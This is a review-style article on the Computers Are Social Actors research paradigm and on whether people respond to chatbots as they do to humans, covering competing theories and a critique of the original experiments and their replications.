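# Do people respond to a chatbot as they would to a human partner? The "Computers Are Social Actors" claim and its tests

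## What the claim of equal response says

Computers Are Social Actors (CASA) is a research paradigm in communication and human–computer interaction. Its central thesis is that people apply to computers the social rules they apply to one another, although they know that computers are machines. Clifford Nass, a sociologist in Stanford University's communication department who had worked as a computer scientist at IBM and Intel, began this research in the early 1990s. Nass (1992), *Computers Are Social Actors*, a talk to a Stanford design seminar, described experiments in which experienced computer users judged machines by rules of human conduct, such as the rule that praise of others deserves more credit than praise of oneself. For the paradigm, later writers usually cite Nass, Steuer and Tauber (1994), *Computers are social actors*, a paper in the proceedings of the main conference on human–computer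 interaction.

Nass's colleague Byron Reeves had been studying how viewers respond to film and television, and the two combined their projects. In *The Media Equation* (1996), they drew on thirty-five studies to defend a broader thesis, that "media equal real life". This thesis covers physical as well as social responses. For example, viewers attend to an object that seems to fly out of a screen much as they would to one in the room. CASA is the part of the thesis that concerns computers and social rules, and it is the part relevant to chatbots.

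### What counts as a social response

In this literature, a response is social when a person treats a machine according to a rule for treating people. Reeves and Nass took such rules from published social psychology. They started with a finding, such as that people like those who flatter them, and replaced the person with a computer to predict that people will like computers that flatter them. They then made the same substitution in the original experiment, replacing a human tutor who praised students with a computer tutor, and checked whether the new results matched the old ones. They tested politeness, flattery, teamwork and personality this way. In the best-known case, people rated a computer more kindly when they answered the questions about it on that same computer.

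Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, explained why they thought the behaviour they observed differed from shouting at a car that will not start. Shouting at a car is brief, the driver knows it is silly, and only some drivers do it. The behaviour in their laboratory lasted through a session of about fifty minutes, the participants did not notice it in themselves, and the experimenters had predicted it from theories of human groups.

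Nass, Fogg and Moon wrote that people behave "as if" computers warranted human treatment while knowing that they do not. The thesis is therefore about behavior, and it can be true even if nobody is fooled. The early vocabulary made this a little unclear. In the summary of his 1992 talk, Nass described the participants as exhibiting anthropomorphism. By 1996, Reeves and Nass used that word only for the mistaken belief that an object is human. They called such a belief rare and denied that the media equation rested on it.

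The boundary of this definition is still unclear. In his review of *The Media Equation*, Paul Dourish pointed out that an object can carry social meaning without anyone treating it as a social actor. A colleague's open office door affects whether a visitor walks in, but the visitor is not responding to the door as if it were a person. Dourish complained that Reeves and Nass left no room for this kind of social meaning. The complaint is fair, so an experimenter who finds that people behave differently towards two machines still has to show that a rule about people explains the difference.

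The thesis surprised people because they already had good explanations for such behaviour in others. Reeves and Nass opened their book with several cases. Preschool children expect the popcorn on a television screen to spill if someone turns the set upside down. A novice grins and says hello to an animated dog. Computer specialists discuss a hopping robot as if it had a personality. Each case looks like a correctable exception, because the children are young, the novice is new to the machine and the specialists are using a handy metaphor. Reeves and Nass admitted that they had begun with the same view, and stated the natural objection in the first person: "I know that computers don't have feelings."

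Reeves and Nass held that experience with computers does not remove the social response. For their politeness experiments, they chose people who used computers daily, many of whom wrote programs, and who would therefore be the least likely to credit a computer with feelings. When the experimenters later explained what they had predicted, the participants denied that they would ever behave that way. Reeves and Nass took these denials as a sign that the response was automatic (Nass later preferred the word "mindless"). They accepted that people can think their way out of a social response, as a frightened filmgoer does by repeating that it is only a movie, but held that this takes effort that is hard to keep up.

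If people cannot report their own social responses, their denials are not evidence against the thesis, and their agreement would be only weak evidence for it. To test it, experimenters have to compare what different groups do.

### Three claims under one name

Writers who invoke CASA have at least three different claims in mind:

- The social-rules claim: people apply some human social rules to computers.
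- The equal-strength claim: people respond to a computer as strongly as they respond to a person.
- The belief-independence claim: people's perceptions of a partner do not depend on whether they believe it to be a machine or a human.

Recent overviews usually attribute the social-rules claim to the paradigm. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) credits the CASA experiments with showing that users apply norms of politeness and reciprocity, and judge personality, while recognising that they are dealing with machines. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) is even more cautious. It concludes that the baseline response to interactive technology "can be social rather than instrumental", and notes that the evidence comes mostly from single sessions with simple computers that followed fixed rules. Neither says how a computer compares with a human partner.

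Reeves and Nass went further, writing that the rules of interpersonal life "apply equally well to media", and that a researcher can take a paper about how people respond to people, replace the word "human" with "computer", and get the same results. Elsewhere they softened this by calling people's dealings with media "fundamentally" social, with some emphasis on the adverb. Dourish nonetheless read their book as saying that people respond to media just as they do to other people, which is a reasonable reading. He accepted the experimental results but doubted that they supported so broad a conclusion.

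The design of the experiments supports that doubt. Nass, Fogg and Moon asked 56 students to rank items by their usefulness for surviving in a desert, and then to exchange views on each item with a computer. The researchers told some students that they would be evaluated jointly with the computer, and told the rest that only their own work would count. Comparing these groups can show whether a shared evaluation changes how people treat a computer, but not whether they treat it as they would a human teammate, because no student had one. The paper nevertheless describes the effects of teaming up with a computer as "the same as" those of teaming up with a human in its abstract, and as only "similar" in its last sentence.

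Suppose, for example, that a shared evaluation raises people's willingness to cooperate by two points on a ten-point scale when the teammate is human, and by half a point when it is a computer. With enough participants, an experimenter would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction in both settings. The social-rules claim would be true, but the equal-strength claim would be false because the effect would be four times as large with a human teammate.

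The belief-independence claim, by contrast, concerns what people think the partner is, regardless of what it actually is. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) stated it explicitly in *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, a study of a chatbot that asked for charitable donations. They interpreted CASA to mean that the processes by which people form perceptions of a conversation partner "do not differ depending on the perceived identity of the partner". They inferred that people may perceive a supposed machine and a supposed human similarly, and therefore hypothesized that the two identities yield "equivalent" outcomes, in donations as well as in impressions.

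Each of those steps adds to the claim. The same mental process can give different results when it starts from different expectations. For example, a reader may look for warmth in the same phrases whether a person or a machine wrote them, but still begin with a lower opinion of the machine. "Equivalent" is also stronger than "similar", because it implies that any difference is smaller than some stated limit.

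Nass's own position lay somewhere between these claims. *Does Humanity Matter?* (Appel, von der Pütten and colleagues, 2012) quotes a review by Nass and Youngme Moon, who said that, with few exceptions, participants who believed their partner was human had not responded more socially than those who believed it was a computer. That is close to the belief-independence claim. But the paper also quotes what Nass and his co-workers wrote after one of the exceptions, an experiment about humour. They suggested that socialness might be "a continuum rather than a dichotomy", which would mean that people could respond socially to a machine and more socially to a person.

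Evidence for the social-rules claim is therefore not evidence for the equal-strength or belief-independence claims, and either of those two can be true without the other. A clumsy chatbot may get a cooler response than a skilled human conversationalist because its messages are worse, even if believing that the partner is a program makes no difference. A fluent program might write better messages than most people do, but lose the extra goodwill they earn when readers learn that it is a program. The two responses would then be equal even though belief matters a great deal. Whether people respond to a chatbot as they would to a human partner, given the same messages, depends on whether the belief-independence claim is true.

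### Who writes, what the label says and what the reader thinks

Testing that claim requires distinguishing the actual source of the messages from the partner's displayed and believed identities. The actual source is who or what produces the messages, the displayed identity is the label on the screen, and the believed identity is what the reader thinks the partner is. If a person types messages in a chat window labeled "chatbot" and a well-timed joke makes the reader suspect a human, the actual source and believed identity are human, but the displayed identity is a chatbot. Any other combination can also occur.

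Appel and colleagues told half of their participants that their partner was an artificial intelligence program and the other half that it was another participant. In both cases, an experimenter in the next room triggered every question by hand. For the half who expected a program, this was a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person produces what participants attribute to a machine. To make the labels convincing, the researchers also varied what participants saw when they communicated by text. Those who expected a human saw a window like that of a messenger service, a delay of 15 to 30 seconds before the next question, and a notice that the other participant was typing. Those who expected a computer saw a plain text window. Either the label or these other cues could therefore have contributed to a difference between the two text groups.

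In *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003), Shechtman and Horowitz used a program that chose every reply from a table of prepared comments. They told some participants that they were talking to a computer program and others that they were talking to a student next door, and afterwards asked whether they had believed this. Of 142 participants, ten had doubted that their supposed human partner was a person, and two had suspected that a person was behind the supposed computer. Shechtman and Horowitz left these twelve out of the analysis, so all the remaining participants had believed what they were told.

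In the donation study, a chatbot talked with all 790 participants. Shi and colleagues displayed its name as either "Jessie" or "Jessie [bot]". They treated "Jessie" as the human version, although the name alone did not identify Jessie as a person. Participants could easily draw their own conclusions, and Shi and colleagues analysed what people thought Jessie was as well as which name they had seen.

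The two comparisons differ because an experimenter can randomly assign labels but not beliefs. People who decide that Jessie is human may differ from the rest in other ways, or may have had a smoother conversation, and either could affect how they respond. Randomisation therefore protects only the comparison by label, whereas the belief-independence claim is about belief.

Here the actual source means whoever or whatever selects the messages during the conversation. That was a program in both studies, although the donation chatbot built its replies from sentences people had written in earlier conversations, and people also wrote the comments in Shechtman and Horowitz's table. Other researchers vary both the writer and the label, as in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), where some replies came from people and some from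 an AI. This lets them separate the effect of better wording from the effect of the label.

### Two meanings of "disclosure"

The word "disclosure" causes confusion in this field because it has two unrelated meanings. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (2026) defines self-disclosure as revealing one's thoughts, facts and emotions to others. *Replika in the Metaverse*, an article on a companion chatbot, describes a typical study in which Ho and colleagues had 98 people use an online chat platform to confide in a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a person. Identity disclosure is telling people that their partner is a machine. Laws on bots, such as the California law that Shi and colleagues discuss, deal with this second kind.

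Both kinds of research are called disclosure studies, and within a few pages Shi and colleagues use "disclosure" for both what people reveal in conversation and the tag "[bot]" after Jessie's name. Self-disclosure studies usually measure what participants reveal, while in identity-disclosure studies the researcher reveals what the partner is and measures something else, such as donations. One experiment can do both, for example by telling half the participants that their partner is a machine and measuring how much each half confides.

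Researchers also apply the term self-disclosure to text that a program produces, and use word-counting software to score AI-written replies for it. The program has no private life to reveal, so here the term describes only the form of the words. In a conversation that Shi and colleagues print in full, one message under the name Jessie mentions what it would be like to raise "my kids" in Syria. A participant who saw no "[bot]" tag would have read this apparent self-disclosure without any identity disclosure.

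## Theories that predict the same or a different response

In an example adapted from the donation study by Shi and colleagues, two groups of people chat online with a partner that asks "Do you have kids?", replies to the answer, and then requests a donation to a children's charity. The messages and their timing are the same in both groups, but one group sees the label "human" and the other sees "bot". Everyone believes the label. If the belief-independence claim is true, the two groups will answer the question in the same way and give the same amount on average. Theories of how people respond to machines disagree about whether this will happen.

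### How cues trigger human scripts

The best-known argument for a similar response comes from Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*. It relies on the idea of a social script, a learned routine for a familiar situation. Someone who has ordered drinks in many bars can order one in a new bar with hardly a thought. Nass and Moon argued that computers set off such routines in four steps:

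1. The machine displays social cues. The main ones are natural language, replies that depend on several earlier inputs (interactivity), and a role that people usually fill, such as tutor or salesperson.
2. These cues lead the user to classify the machine as something that merits a social response.
3. The classification activates a script for dealing with people.
4. The user follows the script and overlooks the signs that the partner is a machine.

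Nass and Moon called the last step mindlessness, a term they took from the psychologist Ellen Langer. A mindless person still thinks, but commits early to one reading of a situation and stops looking for information that would change it. In the donation example, users in the "bot" group do not act on the label, though it stays on the screen. They see the kind of question that strangers ask each other, answer it as they would a stranger's, and then feel the usual awkwardness about refusing a new acquaintance.

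*Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) identifies two conditions for the account in the early papers. The machine must display enough social cues, and the user must see it as the source of the messages rather than a channel for someone else's. The first condition is vague. Gambino and colleagues concede that nobody can set a universal number of cues, since people and situations vary, although they are confident that a stapler with googly eyes has too few. Nass and Moon also left open whether any of their three cues is necessary or sufficient.

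Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested the second condition. People may be polite to a computer because they are thinking of the programmer who wrote its messages. In the first study, all participants had the same interaction with a computer, but the researchers told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. If users already have a programmer in mind, this information should not change their responses. The two groups responded differently, so Sundar and Nass concluded that people normally treat the computer itself as the source. That conclusion supports CASA, but the finding is a problem for the belief-independence claim, because people's responses to the same interaction changed with what they believed about its source.

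Nass and Moon, like Reeves and Nass before them, rejected anthropomorphism as the explanation. They defined it as a "thoughtful, sincere belief" that an object has human characteristics, but the users in their experiments denied holding such a belief. Nass and Moon also did not think the participants were knowingly playing along.

This argument excludes anthropomorphism only if anthropomorphism is always conscious. Kim and Sundar (2012), in *Anthropomorphism of computers*, doubted that it is. They varied whether a health website had a human-like character and how interactive the site was. They distinguished users who consciously attributed humanness to the site from users who judged it in human terms without reflecting on it, and found evidence for the unreflective kind. People may therefore tend to see a machine as human even if they deny it when asked.

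Even if Nass and Moon are right that people respond to computers mindlessly, it does not follow that people respond to a chatbot as they would to a human. In one study they reviewed, viewers thought a television set presented as a specialist in one type of programme provided better content than a set presented as a generalist. Nass and Moon counted this as mindless too, but the viewers were responding to a label. Someone could respond just as mindlessly to the word "bot" by applying a ready-made opinion of bots. To predict equal donations from the theory, we must also assume that the conversation triggers a stronger automatic response than the label does.

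### Scripts for machines

By 2020 several experiments had contradicted CASA's predictions. Gambino and colleagues suggested two reasons. Participants might have worked out that the partner was a machine and deliberately treated it as one. Or they might have followed a script mindlessly, as CASA holds, but one they had learned from dealing with machines.

Gambino and colleagues developed the second idea. In the early 1990s few people had a script for conversing with a computer, so they borrowed one from conversation with people. Since then they have had far more practice. Smartphone ownership among American adults rose from 35% in 2011 to 81% in 2019, and repeated use of voice assistants became common. Gambino and colleagues argue that people now have scripts specifically for "media agents", their term for technologies with enough social cues to seem like a possible source of social interaction.

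Gambino and Liu (2022), in *Considering the Context to Build Theory in HCI, HRI, and HMC*, explain how people might acquire such scripts. People learn much of how to treat one another by watching others. For example, a child on a playground can see what happens to a bully without being involved. Conversations with a phone or laptop are often private and harder to observe, so people learn about machines mainly from their own experience. Their scripts for machines may therefore be quite personal.

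Gambino and Liu also argue that a machine partner changes what people are trying to achieve. In conversation, people usually have a primary goal, such as persuading someone, and secondary goals that restrain them, such as not embarrassing the other person. The secondary goals may weaken when the partner is a machine. Gambino and Liu cite research in which about 10% of users' language towards machine agents was abusive, and a study of 59 adolescents in which nearly 40% were aggressive towards a female teaching agent.

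In the donation example, a user who thinks of bots as automated forms might answer the question about children with a single digit and refuse the donation without apologizing, because they see nobody to offend. A user who is used to a companion chatbot might answer at length and give generously. A third, who has never used a chatbot, might ignore the label and fall back on the human script. Gambino and colleagues' theory is compatible with all three responses. Lew and Walther (2022), in *Social Scripts and Expectancy Violations*, criticized the theory for giving no examples of how to measure the difference between a human script and a machine script.

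The theory implies that the effect of the label should change with experience, and Gambino and colleagues called for studies that follow users over time. The evidence they had was mixed. Children's social responses to robots faded in one study, while smartphone users in another came to trust a software agent over two months. Such studies are harder to interpret when the chatbot has memory because, as *The User-In-Context Framework* points out, a chatbot that adapts to its user behaves differently at the five-hundredth interaction than at the tenth. If a user has become warmer towards it, the reason may be that the user has learned a new script or that the chatbot has become a better partner.

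### Stronger and weaker cues

In *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, Lombard and Xu (2021) address a question Nass and Moon left open: how many cues are enough? They rename the paradigm Media Are Social Actors (MASA) and divide cues into primary and secondary. A primary cue is enough by itself to make people perceive a social being, though no single one is necessary. Examples are a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice, and a human or animal shape. A secondary cue, such as size, movement, a machine-like voice or language, is neither sufficient nor necessary. They justify the ranking by evolution, noting that infants respond to fearful and angry faces and that adults see faces in the fronts of cars. They expect the quality of the cues to matter more than their number.

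The ranking lets Lombard and Xu combine the two explanations that Nass and Moon had treated as rivals. Many strong cues produce a social response that people can hardly help, which they call mindless anthropomorphism. When the cues are few and weak, a social response takes some deliberate imagination, as when drivers name their cars, and they call this mindful anthropomorphism. They needed both because neither explanation fit all the evidence. Some people laughed when a robot greeted them, which suggests that they noticed how odd it was. In an experiment by Eun-Ju Lee, adding a cartoon character to a computer made it more likeable and trustworthy. If a more human appearance drove social responses, the character should also have made the computer's flattery more effective, but it did not.

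The University of Florida's *The Psychological Mechanisms Behind Users’ Social Response to Emerging Technologies* describes a later study of technologies ranging from books and televisions to smart speakers. Mindlessness accounted for people's social responses better than mindfulness did. However, the mindful and mindless patterns were highly correlated, so the study is weak evidence about which one produced the response in any particular case.

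Text chatbots do not fit easily into this scheme. Language is only a secondary cue, so a plain chat window should produce weak social responses that depend on deliberate thought, and people who are thinking about their partner will probably take the label into account. But Lombard and Xu also hold that responsiveness alone should be sufficient for a social response, and they count the timing and relevance of a chatbot's replies as part of responsiveness. A good text chatbot is highly responsive but has no face, so the theory can predict either a strong or a weak response to the bot in the donation example.

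Lombard and Xu deny that treating machines differently from people would refute their Media Are Social Actors (MASA) paradigm. They argue that people also treat children, strangers and friends differently, and that all of those responses are social. This is a reasonable defence of the social-rules claim. But if any systematic behaviour towards a machine counts as social, MASA makes no prediction about whether the "bot" group will give as much as the "human" group.

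### Why the label might matter

Other theories start from the partner's identity. The social psychologist Jim Blascovich and colleagues proposed a threshold model in 2002 to explain when characters in virtual reality influence people. Its two main variables are agency, how far users believe that a real person controls the character, and behavioural realism, how closely the character acts as a person would. Each can compensate for a lack of the other, and influence begins once the two together cross a threshold. Even a crude character can therefore affect users who think a person controls it, but it has to behave very realistically if they think a program does. The threshold is lower for automatic reactions, such as flinching, than for considered ones. Nowak and Fox (2018) draw on this model alongside CASA in *Avatars and Computer-Mediated Communication* to explain how people perceive digital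 characters.

In the donation example, the model predicts that the "human" group will give more, unless the bot converses well enough to cross the threshold even when people don't believe it is a person. Any gap should also be wider for donating, which takes some thought, than for a reflex such as answering a greeting.

In *Avatars versus agents* (2015), Jesse Fox and colleagues tested the central prediction with a meta-analysis of 32 studies. Overall, characters had more influence when participants believed a person controlled them (avatars) than when they believed a computer did (agents). The difference was larger in cooperative and competitive tasks than in neutral ones. Gambino and colleagues, including Fox, cite the meta-analysis as evidence that people perceive media agents and humans differently.

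Another of its findings fits the threshold model less well. The gap between avatars and agents was larger in studies where a person secretly controlled the character in both conditions than in studies where a computer did. A character controlled by a person should behave more realistically, so under the threshold model the gap should have closed. This is a reason to doubt that more realistic behaviour always closes the gap, but it does not refute the model, because the comparison is between different studies, which may have differed in other ways.

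The "uncanny valley of mind" hypothesis implies that more humanlike behaviour could widen the difference between how people respond to a chatbot and to a person. In the original uncanny valley, described by the roboticist Masahiro Mori, people like machines more as they look more human, until a near-perfect copy suddenly repels them. The later version concerns apparent thoughts and feelings instead of appearance. In *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, Jan-Philipp Stein and Peter Ohler (2017) showed 92 people the same emotional dialogue between two characters in virtual reality. People found the scene eerier when they believed that the characters were autonomous artificial intelligences. By this reasoning, a chatbot that asks about a user's children and then replies with apparent tenderness may unsettle the user, even if the same words would seem kind from a person.

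In response to the original uncanny valley, Lombard and Xu argue that eeriness is itself a strong social response. They may be right, but a user who feels uneasy about the partner is unlikely to be as generous as one who feels charmed, and under the belief-independence claim the two should respond alike.

S. Shyam Sundar, who had tested the hidden-programmer explanation with Nass, later proposed that people judge machines by a stereotype, which he called the machine heuristic. Lew and Walther quote him as saying that people think of AI as "precise, accurate, objective, neutral" and unlikely to gossip, but also as "unemotional, cold, transactional". These beliefs could lead to different responses. Someone who trusts a bot not to gossip may tell it more about their children, while someone who finds bots cold may see its question as a programmed tactic and its request as a transaction. (Users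 may also suspect a tactic when a person asks. Research on persuasion knowledge studies how people understand others' attempts to influence them.) The heuristic predicts that the label will matter, but further assumptions are needed to predict which group will give more. In customer service, the unfavourable beliefs seem to dominate. In *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, a meta-analysis with 1,191 effect sizes, Miederer (2026) takes as given that automation makes customers perceive an agent less favourably, and examines whether risk changes this effect.

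### When a bot exceeds expectations

Expectancy violation theories can predict a better response to a chatbot than to a human. According to these theories, people react more strongly to behaviour they did not expect, so they judge pleasant behaviour more favourably, and unpleasant behaviour more harshly, when it comes as a surprise. If people expect little of a chatbot, they should respond better to one that does well than to an equally good human.

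Lew and Walther first asked 97 people to imagine an online chat with a salesperson and another with a chatbot, and to rate their expectations of each on a seven-point scale. People expected the chatbot to adapt less to them as individuals (4.26, against 5.76 for the salesperson) and to reply somewhat faster (5.63 against 5.17).

In the main experiment, 258 other people watched a simulated chat between a customer and an online shoe shop. Lew and Walther varied three things: whether the shop's representative appeared as a human or a chatbot, whether replies took 8 or 40 seconds, and whether they referred to what the customer had said. For instance, when a customer who had moved to Singapore wanted shoes in size 10E, the representative either mentioned both the city and the size or gave a generic answer about countries and stock. Expectancy violation theory predicts that the attentive chatbot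 will do better than the equally attentive human, and that the slow chatbot will do worse than the equally slow human.

Neither happened. Viewers gave the highest ratings to representatives whose replies were both fast and attentive, whether they were labelled human or chatbot. The label had no significant effect on any of the three measures of credibility. Average competence ratings, for example, were 4.35 for the human and 4.24 for the chatbot. The label did affect social attraction, measured with statements such as "I think Ro could be a friend of mine". The human scored 4.06 and the chatbot 3.30, a difference of about half a standard deviation. This gap did not depend significantly on how fast or how attentive the replies were.

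Lew and Walther concluded that people judge humans and chatbots similarly as service providers but differently as potential companions. Other work also suggests that the difference is in how people relate to the partner. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people made more effort to engage or appease an interviewer whom the researchers identified as human. In the donation example, the label would then have little effect on whether people believe what the partner says about the charity, but more effect on how warmly they talk about their children.

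The experiment has weaknesses as a test of the theories. Viewers watched someone else's chat, so nobody asked them a personal question or requested anything from them. Lew and Walther also measured expectations in a different group, so they could not confirm that the attentive chatbot surprised its viewers. They suggest that the theory might still hold for another reason, because in some versions surprises matter less when they come from a partner who has little to offer, and a shop assistant may be such a partner.

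### What the donation result could refute

The table gives each theory's prediction for the two groups, and the kind of result that would count against it.

| Theory | Prediction when only the label differs | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Human scripts, applied mindlessly | Same answers and same donations | A clear difference between mindless users |
| Scripts for media agents | Depends on the user's experience with machines | A label effect that does not change with experience |
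| Media Are Social Actors | Some social response to both; no prediction about the gap | A voice or face that adds nothing to the response |
| Threshold model | "Human" gets more, unless the bot is realistic enough | "Bot" gets more |
| Uncanny valley of mind | "Human" gets more, above all when the replies are tender | Tender replies help both partners equally |
| Machine heuristic | Franker answers to "bot" or cooler ones; donations could go either way | A label effect no larger among people who hold the stereotype |
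| Expectancy violation | "Bot" gets more if its replies are unexpectedly good | No advantage for a surprisingly good bot |

An experiment that changes only the label and counts the money can directly contradict only some of these theories. A larger total for the "human" group would contradict the prediction from human scripts, but Nass and Moon's supporters could answer that the participants were thinking about the label and so were not mindless. A larger total for the "bot" group would contradict the threshold model and the uncanny valley of mind. Equal totals would be compatible with the threshold model, because it does not state in advance how realistic a bot must be, and its supporters could say that this one was realistic enough.

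Three of the theories are compatible with any total. Supporters of machine scripts could attribute it to what participants had learned from earlier machines, and supporters of the machine heuristic could attribute it to whichever half of the stereotype fits. MASA does not predict a total. To test the first two theories, an experimenter would have to measure people's experience or stereotypes before the chat and use those measurements to predict who will respond differently to the label.

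An experiment would be more informative if it varied the quality of the partner's replies as well as the label. For example, when participants mention their children, some could get a generic acknowledgement and others a warm reply that picks up what they said. On the threshold model, the warm reply should narrow the human partner's advantage over the bot. If the uncanny valley of mind is real, the warm reply should widen that advantage. Expectancy violation theory implies that the warm reply could put the bot ahead, and the human-script account implies no difference between the partners with either reply.

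The experimenter could also distract half of the participants with a second task. If people respond to bots and humans the same way by default and discount the bot only when they stop to think, distraction should shrink the effect of the label. If they apply a learned script or stereotype about machines without thinking, distraction should not shrink it.

Lew and Walther's experiment comes close to the first of these designs, and its results do not match any of the theories well. The human's advantage in social attraction was about as large whether the replies were attentive or generic, so it neither narrowed nor widened as the threshold model and the uncanny valley of mind suggest. The machine heuristic can explain why the chatbot seemed less suitable as a friend, but it also implies that a chatbot should seem more accurate and objective, and viewers did not rate it as more competent. Lew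 and Walther suggested that people may prefer a human companion because it is human, regardless of what either partner does.

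## The original computer experiments and their replications

The human-script account grew out of laboratory experiments that Nass and his colleagues ran at Stanford in the 1990s. Their politeness experiment became the standard example, and other researchers have since repeated it with newer computers, smartphones and robots.

### The politeness experiment

Reeves and Nass explained the rule with the example of Ed Koch, a mayor of New York who liked to ask crowds "How am I doing?" Most people would tell him he was doing well, but they would be franker if a newspaper pollster asked them how the mayor was doing. The answers to Koch should also vary less than the answers to the pollster.

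Nass, Moon and Carney, who published their full report in 1999, put a computer tutor in the mayor's place. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, used their scripts to repeat the experiment and described the four parts of a session:

1. Tutoring: the computer displayed 20 facts about American culture, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date. Students indicated how much they already knew about each one. The instructions claimed that the computer chose the facts to suit the student, but everyone saw the same 20 in the same order.
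2. Testing: students answered 12 multiple-choice questions.
3. Scoring: the computer told every student that the same eight answers were right. It also displayed praise for its own teaching, with lines such as "this computer performed extremely well".
4. Evaluation: students rated the tutoring and scoring on a list of adjectives, including "helpful", "fair" and "friendly". One group did so on the same computer, another on an identical computer elsewhere, and a third on paper.

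The self-praise made the polite answer obvious. Otherwise the experimenters kept social cues to a minimum. The computer had no face or voice, and its text used "this computer" and never "I".

Thirty Stanford undergraduates took part, ten in each group. The overall index of positive ratings averaged 5.6 for students who answered on the same computer and 4.5 for those who moved to a different computer. Answers on the same computer also varied less from student to student. Reeves and Nass describe a first run with 22 people and no paper group, in which people who answered on the same computer gave kinder ratings on 20 of 22 adjectives. In a second run, people who answered on paper were franker than those who answered on the tutoring computer.

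Reeves and Nass called this politeness because every student had the same session, and only the place where they answered differed. Someone judging a tool should rate it the same wherever they answer. Reeves and Nass also answered several objections. The second computer's position in the room could not explain the result, because answering on paper had the same effect. No participant guessed that the study was about politeness. Concern for the programmer's feelings could not explain the result either, because participants who used two computers assumed that one person had programmed both, so such concern should have raised their ratings on either machine.

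One remaining alternative to politeness is that the praise influenced students' opinions and then faded from memory. Moving to another machine adds a pause and takes the student away from the screen that displayed the praise, so this fading would lower ratings after the move.

In a third run, the computer used recorded human speech. The pattern was the same, and Reeves and Nass concluded that voices had made the interaction no more social than text had. This counts against Lombard and Xu's ranking of cues, in which a human-sounding voice should be a much stronger cue than written language, though the voice and text results come from separate experiments.

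### Returning a favour to a computer

Another classic experiment measured work instead of opinions. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, tested the rule that people should help those who have helped them. Each of 76 participants first used a computer that appeared to search the web for information they needed. Half received very useful results and half mediocre ones. Participants could then help a computer build a colour palette suited to human vision by making as many or as few comparisons of colours on its screen as they chose. Half did this on the computer they had just used and half on an identical one.

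Among participants who had received good help, those who stayed at the same computer made 11.0 comparisons on average, while those who moved made 5.9. Those who stayed also worked longer, 104 seconds against 60, and reported feeling happier.

Fogg and Nass added that these participants did better work, but the evidence for this is weaker. They measured quality by the number of correct comparisons, which was 4.47 for those who stayed and 3.19 for those who moved, but people who attempt more comparisons usually get more right. If Fogg and Nass scored every comparison, the share of correct answers was lower among those who stayed, at about 41% compared with 54%.

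The size of the effect is also uncertain. Fogg and Nass report a t value of 14.60 for the number of comparisons, which would mean a gap of almost five standard deviations between groups of 19 people. The significance levels they give fit better if their reported figures are F values, the squares of t values. In that case the gap was about 1.2 standard deviations, which is still large.

Among participants who had received poor help, those who stayed at the same computer made more mistakes and felt less happy than those who moved. If people simply preferred to stay where they were, staying should have improved their work after poor help too. The opposite result looks more like retaliation, as Fogg and Nass called it, although they reported no test of whether these participants also did less work or gave up sooner.

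Nass's group later repeated the study in Japan, where people returned the favour to a second computer only if it was the same brand as the first. Nass attributed this to the importance of group membership in a collectivist culture. If he was right, people were applying a social rule from their own culture to the machines, which supports the social-rules claim better than the same result in both countries would have.

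Other experiments in the series found that people liked computers that flattered them, responded to computer "personalities" and applied gender stereotypes to computer voices. *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993) also found that people treated different voices as distinct agents.

### The missing human partner

These experiments compare one way of using a computer with another. The politeness experiment supports the social-rules claim, but it cannot test the equal-strength claim because nobody in it rated a human tutor. It cannot test the belief-independence claim either, because all the students knew they were using a computer.

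Nass and his colleagues relied on earlier psychology for the human side of the comparison. The teamwork experiment shows why this is risky. The researchers told some students that they would share an evaluation with the computer, and some that they and the computer were both on the "blue team". In earlier research, badges with a team name had been enough to make people more open to messages from teammates. With the computer, the team name had no detectable effect on any measure, while the shared evaluation affected all of them.

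The obvious explanation is that people respond to a team name when their teammates are human but not when the teammate is a computer. Nass and colleagues suggested instead that a team name would have no effect among humans either if people knew they did not depend on one another. Including a group of students with human teammates could have shown which explanation was right.

*Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) has the same gap. It was meant to examine whether flattery from a computer has the same effects as flattery from a human, but all 41 participants received their feedback from a computer.

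Nass later acknowledged the limitation. In *When a Talking-Face Computer Agent is Half-Human and Half-Humanoid*, Gong and Nass (2007) wrote that CASA research had "primarily compared one computer to another". In their first experiment, 80 people disclosed information to a talking face on a screen. The face and the voice were each either a real person's or computer-generated. People trusted the character less, and took longer to judge it, when one was real and the other artificial. Gong and Nass concluded that people place humans and humanlike artificial characters in different categories. The experiment shows that people notice the difference and that it affects their trust, but not that they treat the two differently as partners.

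A few experiments from the same period included a human or supposedly human partner. Nass and his co-workers included one in their humour experiment, which was among the exceptions in which people responded more socially to a supposed human. Outside Stanford, Kiesler, Sproull and Waters (1996) studied whether people cooperated with humans and with humanlike computers in a prisoner's dilemma game. The closest case for politeness is the interview study by Aharoni and Fridlund, who concluded that the computer interviewer "did not merit equivalent social status".

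### Repeating the experiment on desktops, phones and robots

In 2022, Heyselaar ran the first direct replication of the politeness study. Of 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands, 74 rated the tutor on the same computer and 58 on an identical one in the next room. Heyselaar left out the paper group because people may answer differently on paper for reasons unrelated to politeness. The table compares the results with those of the original.

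| Measure | Original experiment (20 people in these two groups) | Heyselaar (132 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive ratings, same computer | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Positive ratings, different computer | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Average spread of answers, same computer | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Average spread of answers, different computer | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The original difference in ratings was about 1.6 standard deviations. In an experiment with ten people per group, a difference has to be nearly one standard deviation to reach significance, so significant results from such small groups tend to exaggerate the true effect. Heyselaar chose a sample large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The result makes an effect near the original size very unlikely but does not rule out a small one. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval still includes an advantage of about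 0.3 standard deviations for the same computer.

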